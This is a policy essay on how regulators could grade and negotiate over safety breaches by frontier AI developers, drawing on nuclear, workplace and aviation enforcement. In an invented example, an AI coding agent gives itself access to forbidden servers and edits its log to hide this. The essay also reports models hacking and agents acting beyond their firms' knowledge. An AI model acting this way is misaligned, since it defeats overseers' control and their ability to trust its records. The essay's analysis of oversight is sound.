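The inspector then measures the "risk gap", the difference between the risk people face and the risk that would remain if the firm met the standard. Actual risk depends on how bad the harm could be, how likely it is and how many people it could affect. A metal press with no guard could easily crush a hand, and a proper guard would almost eliminate that risk, so the gap is wide. If the guard is in place but slightly loose, the gap is small. Damage to health may take years to appear, so inspectors assess health hazards by their most credible outcome, according to HSE's *Appendix* on writing enforcement guidance.

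The size of the gap and the authority of the standard together determine an "initial enforcement expectation". Standards set out in regulations have the most authority, followed by recognised industry guidance, and then standards that the inspector has to work out from general principles. A wide gap from a clear legal rule normally leads to a notice and perhaps a prosecution, while a letter may be enough for a modest gap from an unwritten standard.

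The inspector then considers whether the firm has a record of similar incidents, cut corners to save money, and seems willing to put things right. These factors can make the response stricter or more lenient. Strategic factors, such as the public interest and the likely effect on other firms, come last, followed by a review of the decision.

The main advantage of this order is that an inspector's liking for a manager can't lower the danger rating of a machine. The inspector can still be lenient with the firm, but only at a later step, where a reviewer can see it.

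### Nuclear plants: severity first, then credit

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more mechanical procedure, which the NRC (2025) sets out in its Enforcement Policy. Officials consider four things when they assess a violation:

- whether it caused actual harm;
- whether it could credibly have caused harm;
- whether it impeded the NRC's own oversight;
- whether it was wilful, which includes careless disregard for the rules as well as deliberate violation.

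They then assign a severity level. Level I is for violations with serious actual or potential consequences, Level II for significant ones and Level III for moderate ones. Level IV is for violations that are more than minor but had little or no potential to cause harm, and a firm can usually deal with these through its own corrective programme. Anything less is a minor violation, which the firm must correct but which normally leads to no enforcement action.

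A violation can reach the top level without an accident. NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*, in which staff explain the changes that took effect in February 2026, grades potential harm by which barriers to an accident remained. Potential harm is low if at least one barrier that was unlikely to fail remained. It is higher if most or all barriers were missing but only a limited outcome was possible. It is substantial if the firm avoided an accident only by luck. Level I, the top level, covers cases where no barrier was left and the event that would have started an accident happened or very nearly did.

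For Levels I to III, officials decide on a penalty by asking whether the firm deserves credit for finding the violation and whether its correction was prompt and comprehensive.

| Credit for finding it? | Prompt and comprehensive correction? | Normal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No penalty |
| Yes | No | Base penalty |
| No | Yes | Base penalty |
| No | No | Double the base penalty |

Officials skip the question about finding the violation if it is a non-wilful Level III violation and the firm has had no escalated action (broadly, one at Level III or above) in the past two years or two inspections, whichever is longer. The firm then pays nothing if it corrected the problem properly and the base penalty if it didn't. Finally, officials can raise or lower the amount to reflect the circumstances.

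A firm that finds a problem before it causes an event normally gets credit. If an NRC inspector finds the problem first, credit depends on whether the firm should have noticed it earlier. The staff's revisions clarify that a problem found by the firm's contractor counts as found by the firm. A correction counts as comprehensive only if the firm deals with the underlying cause. The NRC also considers whether the firm applied the fix to its other sites with the same weakness.

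In the August 2025 edition, the base penalty for a Level I violation was $360,000 for a power reactor and $18,000 for a university or a small research reactor. The base penalty is 80% of those amounts at Level II and 50% at Level III. A power reactor operator with a Level III violation and no credit would pay $360,000, double the $180,000 base penalty. A Level I penalty cannot be doubled because the base penalty is already the legal maximum, rounded down, for one violation on one day. But the NRC can charge a separate penalty for each day a violation continues. These sums would be trivial to a frontier developer, so an AI regulator should borrow the NRC's steps but not its amounts.

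The NRC handles most violations at power reactors through a separate colour-coded system that normally doesn't lead to a fine. It uses severity levels for reactor violations mainly when they caused actual harm, were wilful or impeded oversight.

### Airlines: can correction work?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers the firm's conduct much earlier. It adopted this approach, now called the Compliance Program, in 2015. When an inspector finds that an airline or a pilot has broken a rule because of a flawed procedure, a misunderstanding or diminished skills, the inspector looks for the cause, agrees on a remedy such as retraining and checks that it happens. The FAA turns to legal enforcement if the conduct was intentional or reckless, if the airline or pilot won't cooperate or doesn't complete the remedy, or if the breach created an unacceptable risk.

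Airlines and pilots know about far more mistakes than inspectors see, and a pilot who expects to lose a licence over an honest error has good reason not to report it. Engineers at an AI company also know about far more mistakes than regulators see, and they have the same reason to keep quiet if they expect to be punished for honest errors.

Starting from conduct is a problem because a cooperative firm can still be dangerous. The FAA covers this with its exception for unacceptable risk, but inspectors can apply that exception sensibly only because aviation has a long record of which mistakes lead to crashes. An AI regulator has no such record, so it would be safer to grade the danger first, as HSE and the NRC do, and then use the FAA's questions to choose between correction and punishment.

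### The factors they share

The three agencies care about much the same facts. For a frontier developer, those facts might look like this:

| Factor | Favours a softer response | Favours a harder response |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm | A tested safeguard was still working | Only luck prevented an accident |
| Actual harm | None, or easily reversed | Injuries or lasting damage |
| Distance from the standard | Safety tests finished two days late | No safety tests |
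| Intent | An honest misreading, recorded at the time | Executives knew and went ahead |
| History | First breach of its kind | The firm promised to fix the same fault last year |
| Candour | The firm reported it and answered fully | The firm hid it |
| Speed of correction | Fixed within days, on every affected model | Fixed only after the regulator insisted |
| Gain | None | An early launch that won customers |

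Regulators should first grade a breach as minor, moderate or serious based on its potential harm, its actual harm and how far the firm fell short of the standard. They can then adjust the grade for the firm's intent, its history and what it gained. Speed of correction should affect the penalty but not the grade, since a quick fix doesn't change how dangerous the fault was before it was fixed. Regulators should not score each factor and add up the scores, because a firm could then offset a grave danger with a clean record and polite conduct.

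Potential harm should usually count for more than actual harm. If two developers release the same model with the same safeguard missing, they take the same risk, even if a criminal exploits only one release. The actual harm is a reason to treat that developer more severely, partly because there are victims to consider, but not a reason to excuse the other.

Candour affects both the grade of a breach and the penalty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats even an accidental failure to report as important, because it depends on its licensees' records to know whether they are safe. It may treat a late report as less serious than a missing one. The NRC generally takes no enforcement action if a firm corrects a false statement before the NRC relies on it or asks about it. Once the NRC has relied on the statement, a correction normally isn't enough to avoid enforcement action. AI regulators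 depend on firms at least as heavily for information, so deliberate concealment should make a breach serious whatever the firm was concealing.

### What is harder for frontier AI

Regulators can't reliably grade breaches by expected harm, because the worst harms from AI are rare and most have never happened. If a missing safeguard raises the annual chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm rises by $900,000 a year, which might be graded as a moderate breach. But nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of ten, so the true figure could as easily be $90,000 or $9 million, and the grade would depend on whose estimate the regulator used.

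Grading a breach by its most credible outcome, as the UK's Health and Safety Executive does, is a decent compromise. Almost any failure at a frontier developer could conceivably lead to disaster, so grading by the worst imaginable outcome doesn't help, and grading by observed harm would make nearly all breaches minor. Counting the barriers that remain, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, makes the grading more concrete, because officials may not know how likely a catastrophic cyberattack is, but they can find out whether the developer's monitoring was switched on.

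Counting barriers is a reliable way to grade a breach only if the barriers work, and AI safeguards have few proven standards. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through 1 attack in 1,000 if they failed independently, but 1 in 10 if the same attacks beat all three. The second case could plausibly happen if, for example, the model that monitors for misuse is a copy of the model it monitors. A regulator should therefore count a safeguard as a barrier only if somebody has seriously tried to break it, preferably in combination with the others.

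In HSE's terms, most AI safety standards are ones an inspector has to work out from general principles, so the initial enforcement expectation would often be a letter. A letter is reasonable where experts disagree about the right safeguard, but it would be too lenient if the developer had installed none, since experts agree that a model with dangerous abilities needs some safeguard.

A third problem is that developers write many of their own duties. If one developer promises to have two outside groups test each model but uses only one, while a competitor promises no outside testing and does none, the more careful developer may be in breach of SB 53 and the competitor, at least on this point, may not. Grading a breach by how far the developer fell short of its promise would therefore encourage developers to promise less.

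It is better to treat the broken promise as a breach but grade it by the danger it created, which may be small here because one group did test the model. The competitor is a harder case. In the EU, the AI Office can still ask whether it met the Act's own duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. In California, the legislature would probably have to act. When a firm breaks a promise that isn't legally binding, the NRC sends a "notice of deviation", asking the firm to explain itself and say when it will put things right. A similar notice would suit AI companies that break their voluntary commitments.

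Intent is also harder to judge when a model acts without instructions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation is usually based on the assumption that the people responsible can foresee and control risks, and argue that autonomous AI makes both less likely to hold. Their work, which Microsoft funded, mostly concerns businesses that use AI. A developer has a weaker excuse than those businesses, because it trained the model and can test it. The regulator needs to know what the developer's staff had seen in earlier tests and what they did about it, but doesn't need to decide what the model intended. It also shouldn't rely on the model's explanation of its actions, which, as Reed and colleagues note, may sound plausible without being true.

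Finally, AI regulators will get little practice at grading breaches. The NRC issued 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), so its staff can compare a new case with dozens of recent ones. A regulator with six developers may go a year without a serious case. Invented examples can partly make up for the lack of real ones.

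### Three invented breaches

#### A late training-data summary

A developer releases a model in the EU and publishes the required summary of its training data five weeks late, because two departments each thought the other was handling it. It reports the delay to the AI Office before anyone asks and adds the task to its launch checklist.

This breach is minor. For five weeks, copyright holders could not check whether the company had used their work, but the delay made nobody less safe and the company gained nothing from it. The AI Office should record the breach, confirm in writing that the company has corrected it, and take no further action.

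If the AI Office has written to the company twice and the summary is still missing, the company is now choosing to break the law, even though the document is no more important than before. The NRC treats a minor violation as more than minor if the firm refuses to correct it within a reasonable time. The AI Office should do the same and begin formal enforcement that could lead to a fine.

#### A missing safeguard

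A developer's framework promises to "monitor high-risk use in real time" for any model that is good at finding security flaws in software. The developer releases such a model and monitors its public chatbot, but not the business customers who connect to the model directly. It says that it vets those customers, so their use isn't high-risk. The regulator thinks the promise covers them. (A real dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex also concerned a safeguard that the company's framework arguably required.)

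Nobody has misused the model, and outside testers found before launch that it reliably refuses to attack real targets. A memo from that time shows that the company's lawyers and engineers sincerely read the promise narrowly. The company has a clean record and offers to extend the monitoring within two weeks.

This is a moderate breach if it is a breach at all. The test should be how an independent safety engineer would have understood the promise at the time of the launch. That is fairer than always reading an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, which would discourage vagueness but also discourage companies from promising anything a lawyer could stretch. If the engineer could have read the promise either way, the regulator should issue a warning that sets a deadline for the monitoring and asks the company to clarify its framework. The warning should also state how the regulator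 reads the promise, so that the company can't plead the same ambiguity again.

If the memo instead recorded the head of safety telling executives that the framework required the monitoring, and the executives launched anyway to beat a competitor, the breach would be serious. It would merit formal enforcement and a penalty that at least removed the gain from launching early.

Suppose instead that the memo is still honest, but new tests show that the model's refusals can be bypassed in an afternoon. The company is no more to blame than before, but the last tested barrier has failed. The regulator should then have the business connection restricted within days, and may still decide that no fine is due.

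#### A concealed loss of control

An AI agent writing code at an AI developer gives itself access to servers it was told not to use, then edits its activity log to hide this. Engineers notice two days later and shut it down. Nobody is hurt. The company analyses the behaviour and concludes that it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which makes the incident reportable under the state laws. Executives relabel it a software bug and report nothing. When the AI Office later sends an information request about such incidents, the company replies that there were none. An employee then uses the whistleblower tool.

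The breach is serious because the agent got past the company's controls, with only luck limiting what it did next, and because the executives deliberately misled a regulator. Under the NRC's steps, the company would get no credit for coming forward. If it had dealt with the agent but not the weakness that let it through, it would also get no credit for correction and would face double the base penalty.

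The AI Office should go straight to formal enforcement over the false answer, which is much easier to prove than a failure to control the agent. A warning would be pointless because the executives already knew what the law required. The AI Office should also run its own tests on the model and stop accepting the company's claims about other incidents without evidence.

If the company had reported the incident the next day, handed over the logs and checked its other agents for the same weakness, the potential harm would have been just as great. But because the company would have found the problem, fixed it and told the truth, the regulator should supervise the repairs closely and probably impose no fine.

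Who hid the breach also matters. The NRC may decide not to formally cite a less serious violation, even a wilful one, if a low-level employee acted alone and the firm promptly came forward and took strong action in response. Suppose a junior engineer altered the incident record, and managers discovered this and told the regulator the same day. The incident would still need investigating, but the company would deserve much the same treatment as one that had reported it from the start.

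### Why publish the policy

Regulators should publish their grading policy, because a discount for self-reporting can't influence a firm that doesn't know about it. A head of safety could then show executives, before they decide whether to report a breach, how much concealing it would increase the fine. Publication would also help the AI Office show that it treats American and European companies alike. Article 101 of the AI Act lists factors such as gravity and duration, but doesn't define a grave breach.

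Officials need the policy too. Mascini and Van Wijk found that Dutch food inspectors used different enforcement styles in comparable cases, and written rules don't prevent this by themselves. NRC staff discovered that they were using the word "programmatic" in different senses when judging how significant a violation was. The revised policy defines both that word and "isolated". An AI regulator would have the same trouble with "loss of control" or "adequate safeguard", and worked examples would probably help more than definitions.

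The usual objection is that firms will game a published policy. Under the NRC's steps, a firm with a clean record pays nothing for a non-wilful Level III violation that it corrects promptly. A developer under a similar rule could skip a test to launch early, then pretend to discover the omission later.

A planned breach is wilful, so the lenient rule wouldn't apply if the regulator could prove the plan. If the regulator couldn't prove it, it should still take away what the firm gained from the breach, even if the firm owes no further penalty. Some gaming is also welcome, because a developer that sets up internal audits only to earn credit for finding its own faults will still find them.

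The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't normally cite a firm for failing to report something it didn't know about, but it can withhold credit from firms that missed reasonable opportunities to spot the problem. An AI regulator should also be able to withhold credit when a developer ignores an outside tester's warning.

The remaining defence against loopholes is official discretion. The NRC can depart from its policy, and HSE's inspectors don't have to follow their model. This makes loopholes less reliable, but it also makes grading less predictable in general. During the latest revision of the NRC's policy, industry commenters complained that words such as "likely" left room for arbitrary decisions, and one wanted officials to explain in writing why they had used their discretion. The staff kept "likely", replying that no two cases are the same. Commissioner Crowell also accepted that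 similar violations can have different circumstances, but thought outcomes should ideally be consistent (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, 2025).

Both sides have a point. An AI regulator could keep its discretion but publish its reasons whenever it responds more harshly or more leniently than normal. With so few cases, this would take little time.

An AI regulator would have to revise its enforcement policy much faster than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. The NRC invited comments on its latest changes in December 2020, and they took effect in February 2026 (NRC, 2026). Frontier developers replace their models several times in that period. The AI regulator could keep its factors and grades stable for years but update the examples annually and add one after each serious case.

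## Negotiating and warning without losing time

Once a regulator has established the facts and graded the breach, it has to decide whether to talk to the firm before taking formal action. Responsive regulation suggests it usually should. The main risk is that talks drag on while the danger continues, so the regulator needs to decide in advance how long they can last and what it will do if they fail.

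### When to talk first

The case for talking first is strongest when the rule is unclear, the harm is reversible, the firm is candid and a fix is available.

When a rule is unclear, the regulator and the developer have a reason to negotiate. Some lawyers argue, for example, that the AI Act doesn't cover models that a developer is still testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official responded that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. A developer that had read the Act more narrowly could fairly ask to discuss this before facing a fine, but not to keep running the same risky tests in the meantime.

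When regulators decide whether to negotiate, the most important question is whether the harm from delay could be reversed. A firm can publish a late document or add a missing monitoring tool, but nobody can recall stolen model weights. If a month's delay could do permanent damage, regulators should not spend that month negotiating, even with an honest firm.

A candid firm volunteers facts that hurt it. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission privately about hacking by their models before the incidents became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, which counts in the companies' favour. However, the Commission learned of some other cases from the press, technology commissioner Virkkunen told reporters in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies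 sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, so even an honest firm can be a poor source of information.

If no fix exists, talks can produce only promises. The regulator should then negotiate about limiting the model's use until somebody finds one.

A breach doesn't have to meet all four conditions. If the rule is clear but the firm admits the breach and can comply within a week, a phone call and a written deadline will end it faster than a formal case would.

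### How long talks can last

Suppose formal enforcement would take F weeks to remove a danger. Talks would last t weeks and have a probability q of removing it instead. If the regulator talks first and starts the formal case only after talks fail, the average wait is:

t + (1 − q) × F

Negotiating before starting formal enforcement saves time on average only if the talks take less time than their chance of success multiplied by the length of enforcement. If enforcement takes 20 weeks and talks have a 60% chance of success, the talks must last less than 12 weeks. Four weeks of talks would cut the average wait from 20 weeks to 12, while 16 weeks would raise it to 24. If the firm has only a 10% chance of agreeing, the regulator should end talks after two weeks.

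The regulator can shorten the wait by preparing the formal case during the talks. If the talks fail after four weeks, the case then needs only another 16 weeks. The average wait falls to 10.4 weeks, and failed talks add no delay. Doing both at once takes more staff, however, and an office with 34 compliance officials has enough only for the more serious breaches.

Officials can only guess q, but they can revise the guess as talks go on. If they conclude from a missed deadline that the chance of success has dropped from 60% to 20%, they should allow at most four more weeks of talks.

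### Running the talks

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside specialists will retest a model after every major update. On 3 March the developer releases an update that lets the model control other computers, and no retest has taken place. A useful opening letter, sent on 4 March, would contain:

- the suspected breach: the update of 3 March went out without the outside retest that the framework promises;
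- the deadlines: the developer switches off the new function by 6 March and completes the retest by 14 April;
- the evidence: the log showing that the function is off, the testers' contract and full report, and the record of who approved the launch;
- the consequence: if any of this is missing on 14 April, the regulator opens a formal case on 15 April;
- the record: the regulator sends minutes of each meeting within two working days, and the developer has three days to correct them.

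Naming the breach precisely prevents the developer from answering an easier question. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) alleged in a multistate letter to OpenAI that the company had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated. If the letter had raised only "concerns about safety", OpenAI could have replied with a description of its safety team.

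The early deadline addresses the danger by requiring the developer to withdraw the untested function from public use. Once that is done, the regulator can set a later deadline for the retest, which addresses the breach.

The evidence should let the regulator check the fix without trusting the firm. A letter in which the chief executive says the retest went well is not enough, because the specialists may have reported something different.

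The consequence has to be something the regulator can and will do, which in California normally means a lawsuit.

Minutes of meetings with the firm stop it from changing its story, let a new official take over halfway through, and allow an outside reviewer to check whether the regulator was too soft. They also make engineers less frank. To counter this, the regulator can promise in its first letter that an early admission will reduce any penalty, but it should keep the admission on file and shouldn't promise to ignore what engineers say.

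The firm should send somebody who understands the model and somebody with the authority to switch parts of it off, so that they can settle questions in the meeting without first asking head office.

### What a warning adds

A regulator can negotiate while it is still unsure whether there was a breach. A warning means the regulator has decided there was one, and it shows the firm how the regulator reads the rule.

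A warning also makes a later case easier to prove. The Commission can fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent failure. A developer that misread an obscure duty might escape a fine the first time, but it will struggle to call the same conduct an honest mistake after receiving a letter explaining the duty. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't mention warnings, so a letter from the AI Office has no legal force of its own, but it is still useful as evidence.

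If the regulator publishes the warning, or an anonymized version of its reasoning, the developer's competitors also learn how the regulator interprets the rule. This is useful where several frameworks contain similar wording.

Repeated warnings become less effective because each one that a firm ignores without punishment is evidence that the regulator is soft. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a new regulator is tough. A tough regulator punishes an ignored warning 80% of the time, and a soft one never does. The penalty is €100 million, and obeying a warning costs €10 million. The table shows the case of a developer that sees its competitors ignore warnings without being punished.

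| Warnings competitors have ignored unpunished | Belief that the regulator is tough | Perceived chance of a penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | €40 million |
| 1 | 17% | 13% | €13 million |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | €3 million |

At first the developer obeys any warning it receives, because it expects ignoring one to cost €40 million and obeying to cost €10 million. After two cases go unpunished, it would ignore a warning because the regulator has lost credibility, even though the law and the maximum fine haven't changed.

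These numbers are invented, and a real firm would also notice budgets, elections and changes of leadership. But a regulator should probably still warn a firm only once about each breach, and only if it is prepared to act on the date in the letter. If it isn't prepared to act, it is better off sending an informal question, which commits it to nothing.

### Structured dialogue

The AI Act provides for structured dialogue at three points. Under Article 91, the AI Office may open a dialogue before it requests information. Under Article 92, it may use a dialogue to learn about a provider's internal testing and safeguards before it requests access to a model. Article 93 provides for dialogue before the Commission requests a measure such as a correction or a withdrawal.

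Because all three articles use the word "may", they give a provider no right to a dialogue, and the AI Office can go straight to the formal step. The articles also set no length, agenda or minimum number of meetings, so the AI Office can impose its own timetable.

Structured dialogue is different from the "technical compliance dialogues" that the AI Office has held with providers since August 2025, which are routine supervisory conversations. The AI Office should tell a provider when it is moving from these to structured dialogue, so that the provider knows the next step could be formal.

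### Binding commitments

If, during the dialogue that precedes a measure, a provider offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The case then ends without a fine for the provider. The Commission may also get a remedy it could not yet have ordered. It can demand mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the clause on commitments in the European Commission's text of Article 93 doesn't mention an evaluation.

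Only providers of models with systemic risk can use this tool, and only for measures that reduce a systemic risk at EU level. A developer that hasn't published its training-data summary can therefore settle the matter only by publishing it.

The other weakness is that the Commission may be unable to fine a firm for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 does not list this among the grounds for a fine. It does list failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", and the Commission could argue that this covers commitments. A firm would reply that it had offered the measure and the Commission had not requested it. EU competition law clearly allows such fines. In 2013, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to offer users the choice of web browsers it had promised.

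Under the AI Act, the safer route is to reopen the case. Article 6 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation lets it reopen closed proceedings when:

- the firm doesn't respect its binding commitments;
- a measure the Commission requested turns out to be ineffective;
- the firm gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks of the model change significantly.

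The Commission would then have to prove the original breach, perhaps two years after the event. So it should finish collecting its evidence before it accepts any commitments, and ask the firm to agree a written statement of facts. If the firm refuses to agree to any facts, this suggests that it wants to be able to contest the breach later.

Precise wording matters just as much, because a vague commitment such as "The provider will strengthen its monitoring" is almost impossible to break. There is much less to argue about in a commitment such as "By 1 June, the provider will monitor all business connections to the model, and an independent expert will test the monitoring every quarter and send the results to the AI Office." Commitments should also cover successor models, since the current one may be off the market within a year.

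Keeping a commitment can help a firm later, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments, including those in the code of practice, when it sets a fine. Making a commitment should not be enough to reduce the fine, since a firm that made one and broke it has a worse record than a firm that never made it.

### Talks and the limitation period

Firms sometimes prolong negotiations so that the time limit for penalties expires. This is hard to do in the EU, because an invitation to structured dialogue restarts the Commission's five-year limit for imposing a fine. Under Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation, information requests, requests for access to a model and the opening of proceedings also restart it.

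Suppose a developer breaks a rule until 1 March 2027 and then stops. If the Commission does nothing, its five-year period for acting ends on 1 March 2032. Inviting the developer to a structured dialogue on 1 June 2027 restarts the period, which then ends on 1 June 2032. An information request can restart it again, but only up to a limit of twice the normal period, which here ends on 1 March 2037, plus any time the case is before the EU's Court of Justice. If the developer had not stopped breaking the rule, the period would not have started.

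Routine compliance dialogues are not on the list. The list isn't exhaustive, so they might count if they formed part of an investigation, but a firm could dispute this years later. The AI Office can avoid that dispute by sending a dated invitation that uses the term "structured dialogue" and names the suspected conduct.

Regulators elsewhere may have no such rule, but they can ask the firm to sign a tolling agreement, in which it promises not to count the time spent in talks toward the deadline for bringing a case. A firm negotiating in good faith loses little by signing one.

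A regulator that has five years left to impose a fine can negotiate without losing that power, but it still has good reason to finish within five weeks. During the talks, the public remains exposed to any risk the breach creates, and the regulator may lose evidence as engineers change jobs and logs expire.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore the law. The dispute was about one condition in the framework, and a regulator could have settled it quickly by talking to OpenAI.

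GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the safety report published with it, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

The Midas Project interprets a High cybersecurity rating as enough to trigger misalignment safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. On this interpretation, OpenAI broke its promise by releasing the model without those safeguards.

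OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the company was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

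Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side, that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI accepted that it had no definitive test for autonomy.

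OpenAI's approach to uncertainty is hard to defend. It assumed the worst when it couldn't rule out dangerous cyber capability, but relied on proxies and assumed the best when it couldn't measure autonomy properly. Its system card also describes the model as capable of "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". A model can work for hours under human direction without being autonomous in the framework's sense, but a regulator would certainly want to ask about that description.

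If the wording was ambiguous, an honest mistake is more plausible, but it is also unclear why OpenAI didn't amend its own document before the launch.

The case met most of the conditions for talking first. The rule was arguably unclear, OpenAI had disclosed its reading, and it could have either added the safeguards or changed the framework and published its reasons. California could have written to the company within a week and asked for:

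- any document from before 5 February showing that OpenAI already read the condition this way;
- the results of the proxy tests for autonomy;
- the Safety Advisory Group's written advice;
- the time it would take to add the safeguards.

The first item is the most important because an interpretation that OpenAI recorded months before the launch would suggest good faith, while one that first appeared in the week of the launch would look like an excuse. Depending on the answers, the state could have accepted a clearer framework, or sent a warning with a deadline for the safeguards and sued if OpenAI missed it.

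The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint since. It may have talked to OpenAI in private, but if so, other developers learned nothing from the result.

In July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards. In September the Midas Project made a new allegation about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had adopted in May. In that framework, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat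 de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI replied that it complied with the law and had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

These are allegations, and a firm may have done an assessment without publishing it. Still, a regulator that had published its view of the February dispute would have been in a better position by September. It could have done so without confirming an investigation, for example by issuing general guidance that firms must clarify an ambiguous promise before launching a model it might cover.

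### California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI

California has negotiated successfully with OpenAI before, although that case concerned a corporate restructuring and not a breach of AI law. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the company wanted to give its commercial arm a more conventional for-profit structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have sued to stop the change.

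In September 2025, during their review, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. They called the deaths unacceptable and said that safe deployment was part of the company's charitable mission and "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). The following month OpenAI restructured, in what KQED describes as a move tied to an agreement with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. The company's main undertakings to the two offices were that:

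- the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control by appointing and removing the company's directors;
- on safety and security matters, those directors would consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests;
- the foundation's safety committee could stop the release of a model;
- OpenAI would stay in California.

The warning worked because the attorneys general had something OpenAI wanted, and every month of talks delayed OpenAI's restructuring. In most enforcement cases, though, delay helps the firm, so regulators should look for similar leverage, such as a launch the firm wants to go ahead smoothly.

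Enforcing the agreement would be harder. In principle, the Attorney General could ask a court to hold OpenAI to its terms, or argue that the foundation's directors had neglected their charitable duties. But most of the promises concern who makes decisions and what they consider. A committee with the power to stop a release can comply without ever stopping one, and it would be difficult to prove that a director had taken the share price into account. The Attorney General also had less leverage once the restructuring was complete, because undoing a finished deal is far more disruptive than blocking a proposed one.

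The attorneys general might have kept more of it by also asking for a few measurable duties, such as a yearly outside audit of the safety committee's decisions. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion, its two claims rested on unfair competition and public nuisance law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

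### The dispute over early enforcement

In the EU, the argument is about how long the AI Office should continue its cooperative approach. In the year before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the office held technical dialogues. Shortly before that date, an official told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue". The European Commission's guidance said the dialogues would continue and, if anything, intensify.

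There is a reasonable case for this. The rules are new and partly unclear, most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, and officials learn a great deal from engineers who are willing to talk to them. The AI Office is also small, and opening a weak case early and losing it would damage its credibility more than waiting a few months would.

In July 2026, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties in appropriate cases. SaferAI's Touzet said they wanted this on the record before the first decisions. The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules, according to the law firm WSGR.

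A second letter, addressed to EU leaders in November, went further and called for the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they also argued the EU needs the capacity to check what providers declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain has separately recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

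The disagreement depends partly on whether the cooperative year improved safety, and outsiders can't tell because the dialogues were private. The public evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission early on the summer's incidents, but OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no training-data summary by March 2026, seven months after the duty began. Persuasion seems to have worked better at getting information than at getting firms to do something they disliked.

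The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. The Commission has begun to use its powers, and on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission always starts with a request for information but could also open investigations. The absence of a fine sixteen weeks after the powers took effect proves very little, because the Commission has to complete several steps before it can impose one.

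The critics have a stronger case for early investigation than for early penalties. Requesting documents and testing models early does little harm if the firm turns out to be innocent, and it helps the Commission judge whether its dialogues are working. A premature fine could do lasting damage. If a provider discussed a particular duty with officials during the cooperative year of 2025 and still hasn't met it, the Commission should count those discussions as the first round of persuasion.

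### Signs that talks are failing

Officials should judge talks by what the firm has changed since the previous meeting. If it has changed nothing twice in a row, the talks are probably not working. Failing talks often feel productive to the people in them because the meetings are friendly, the documents get longer and everyone agrees that safety is important.

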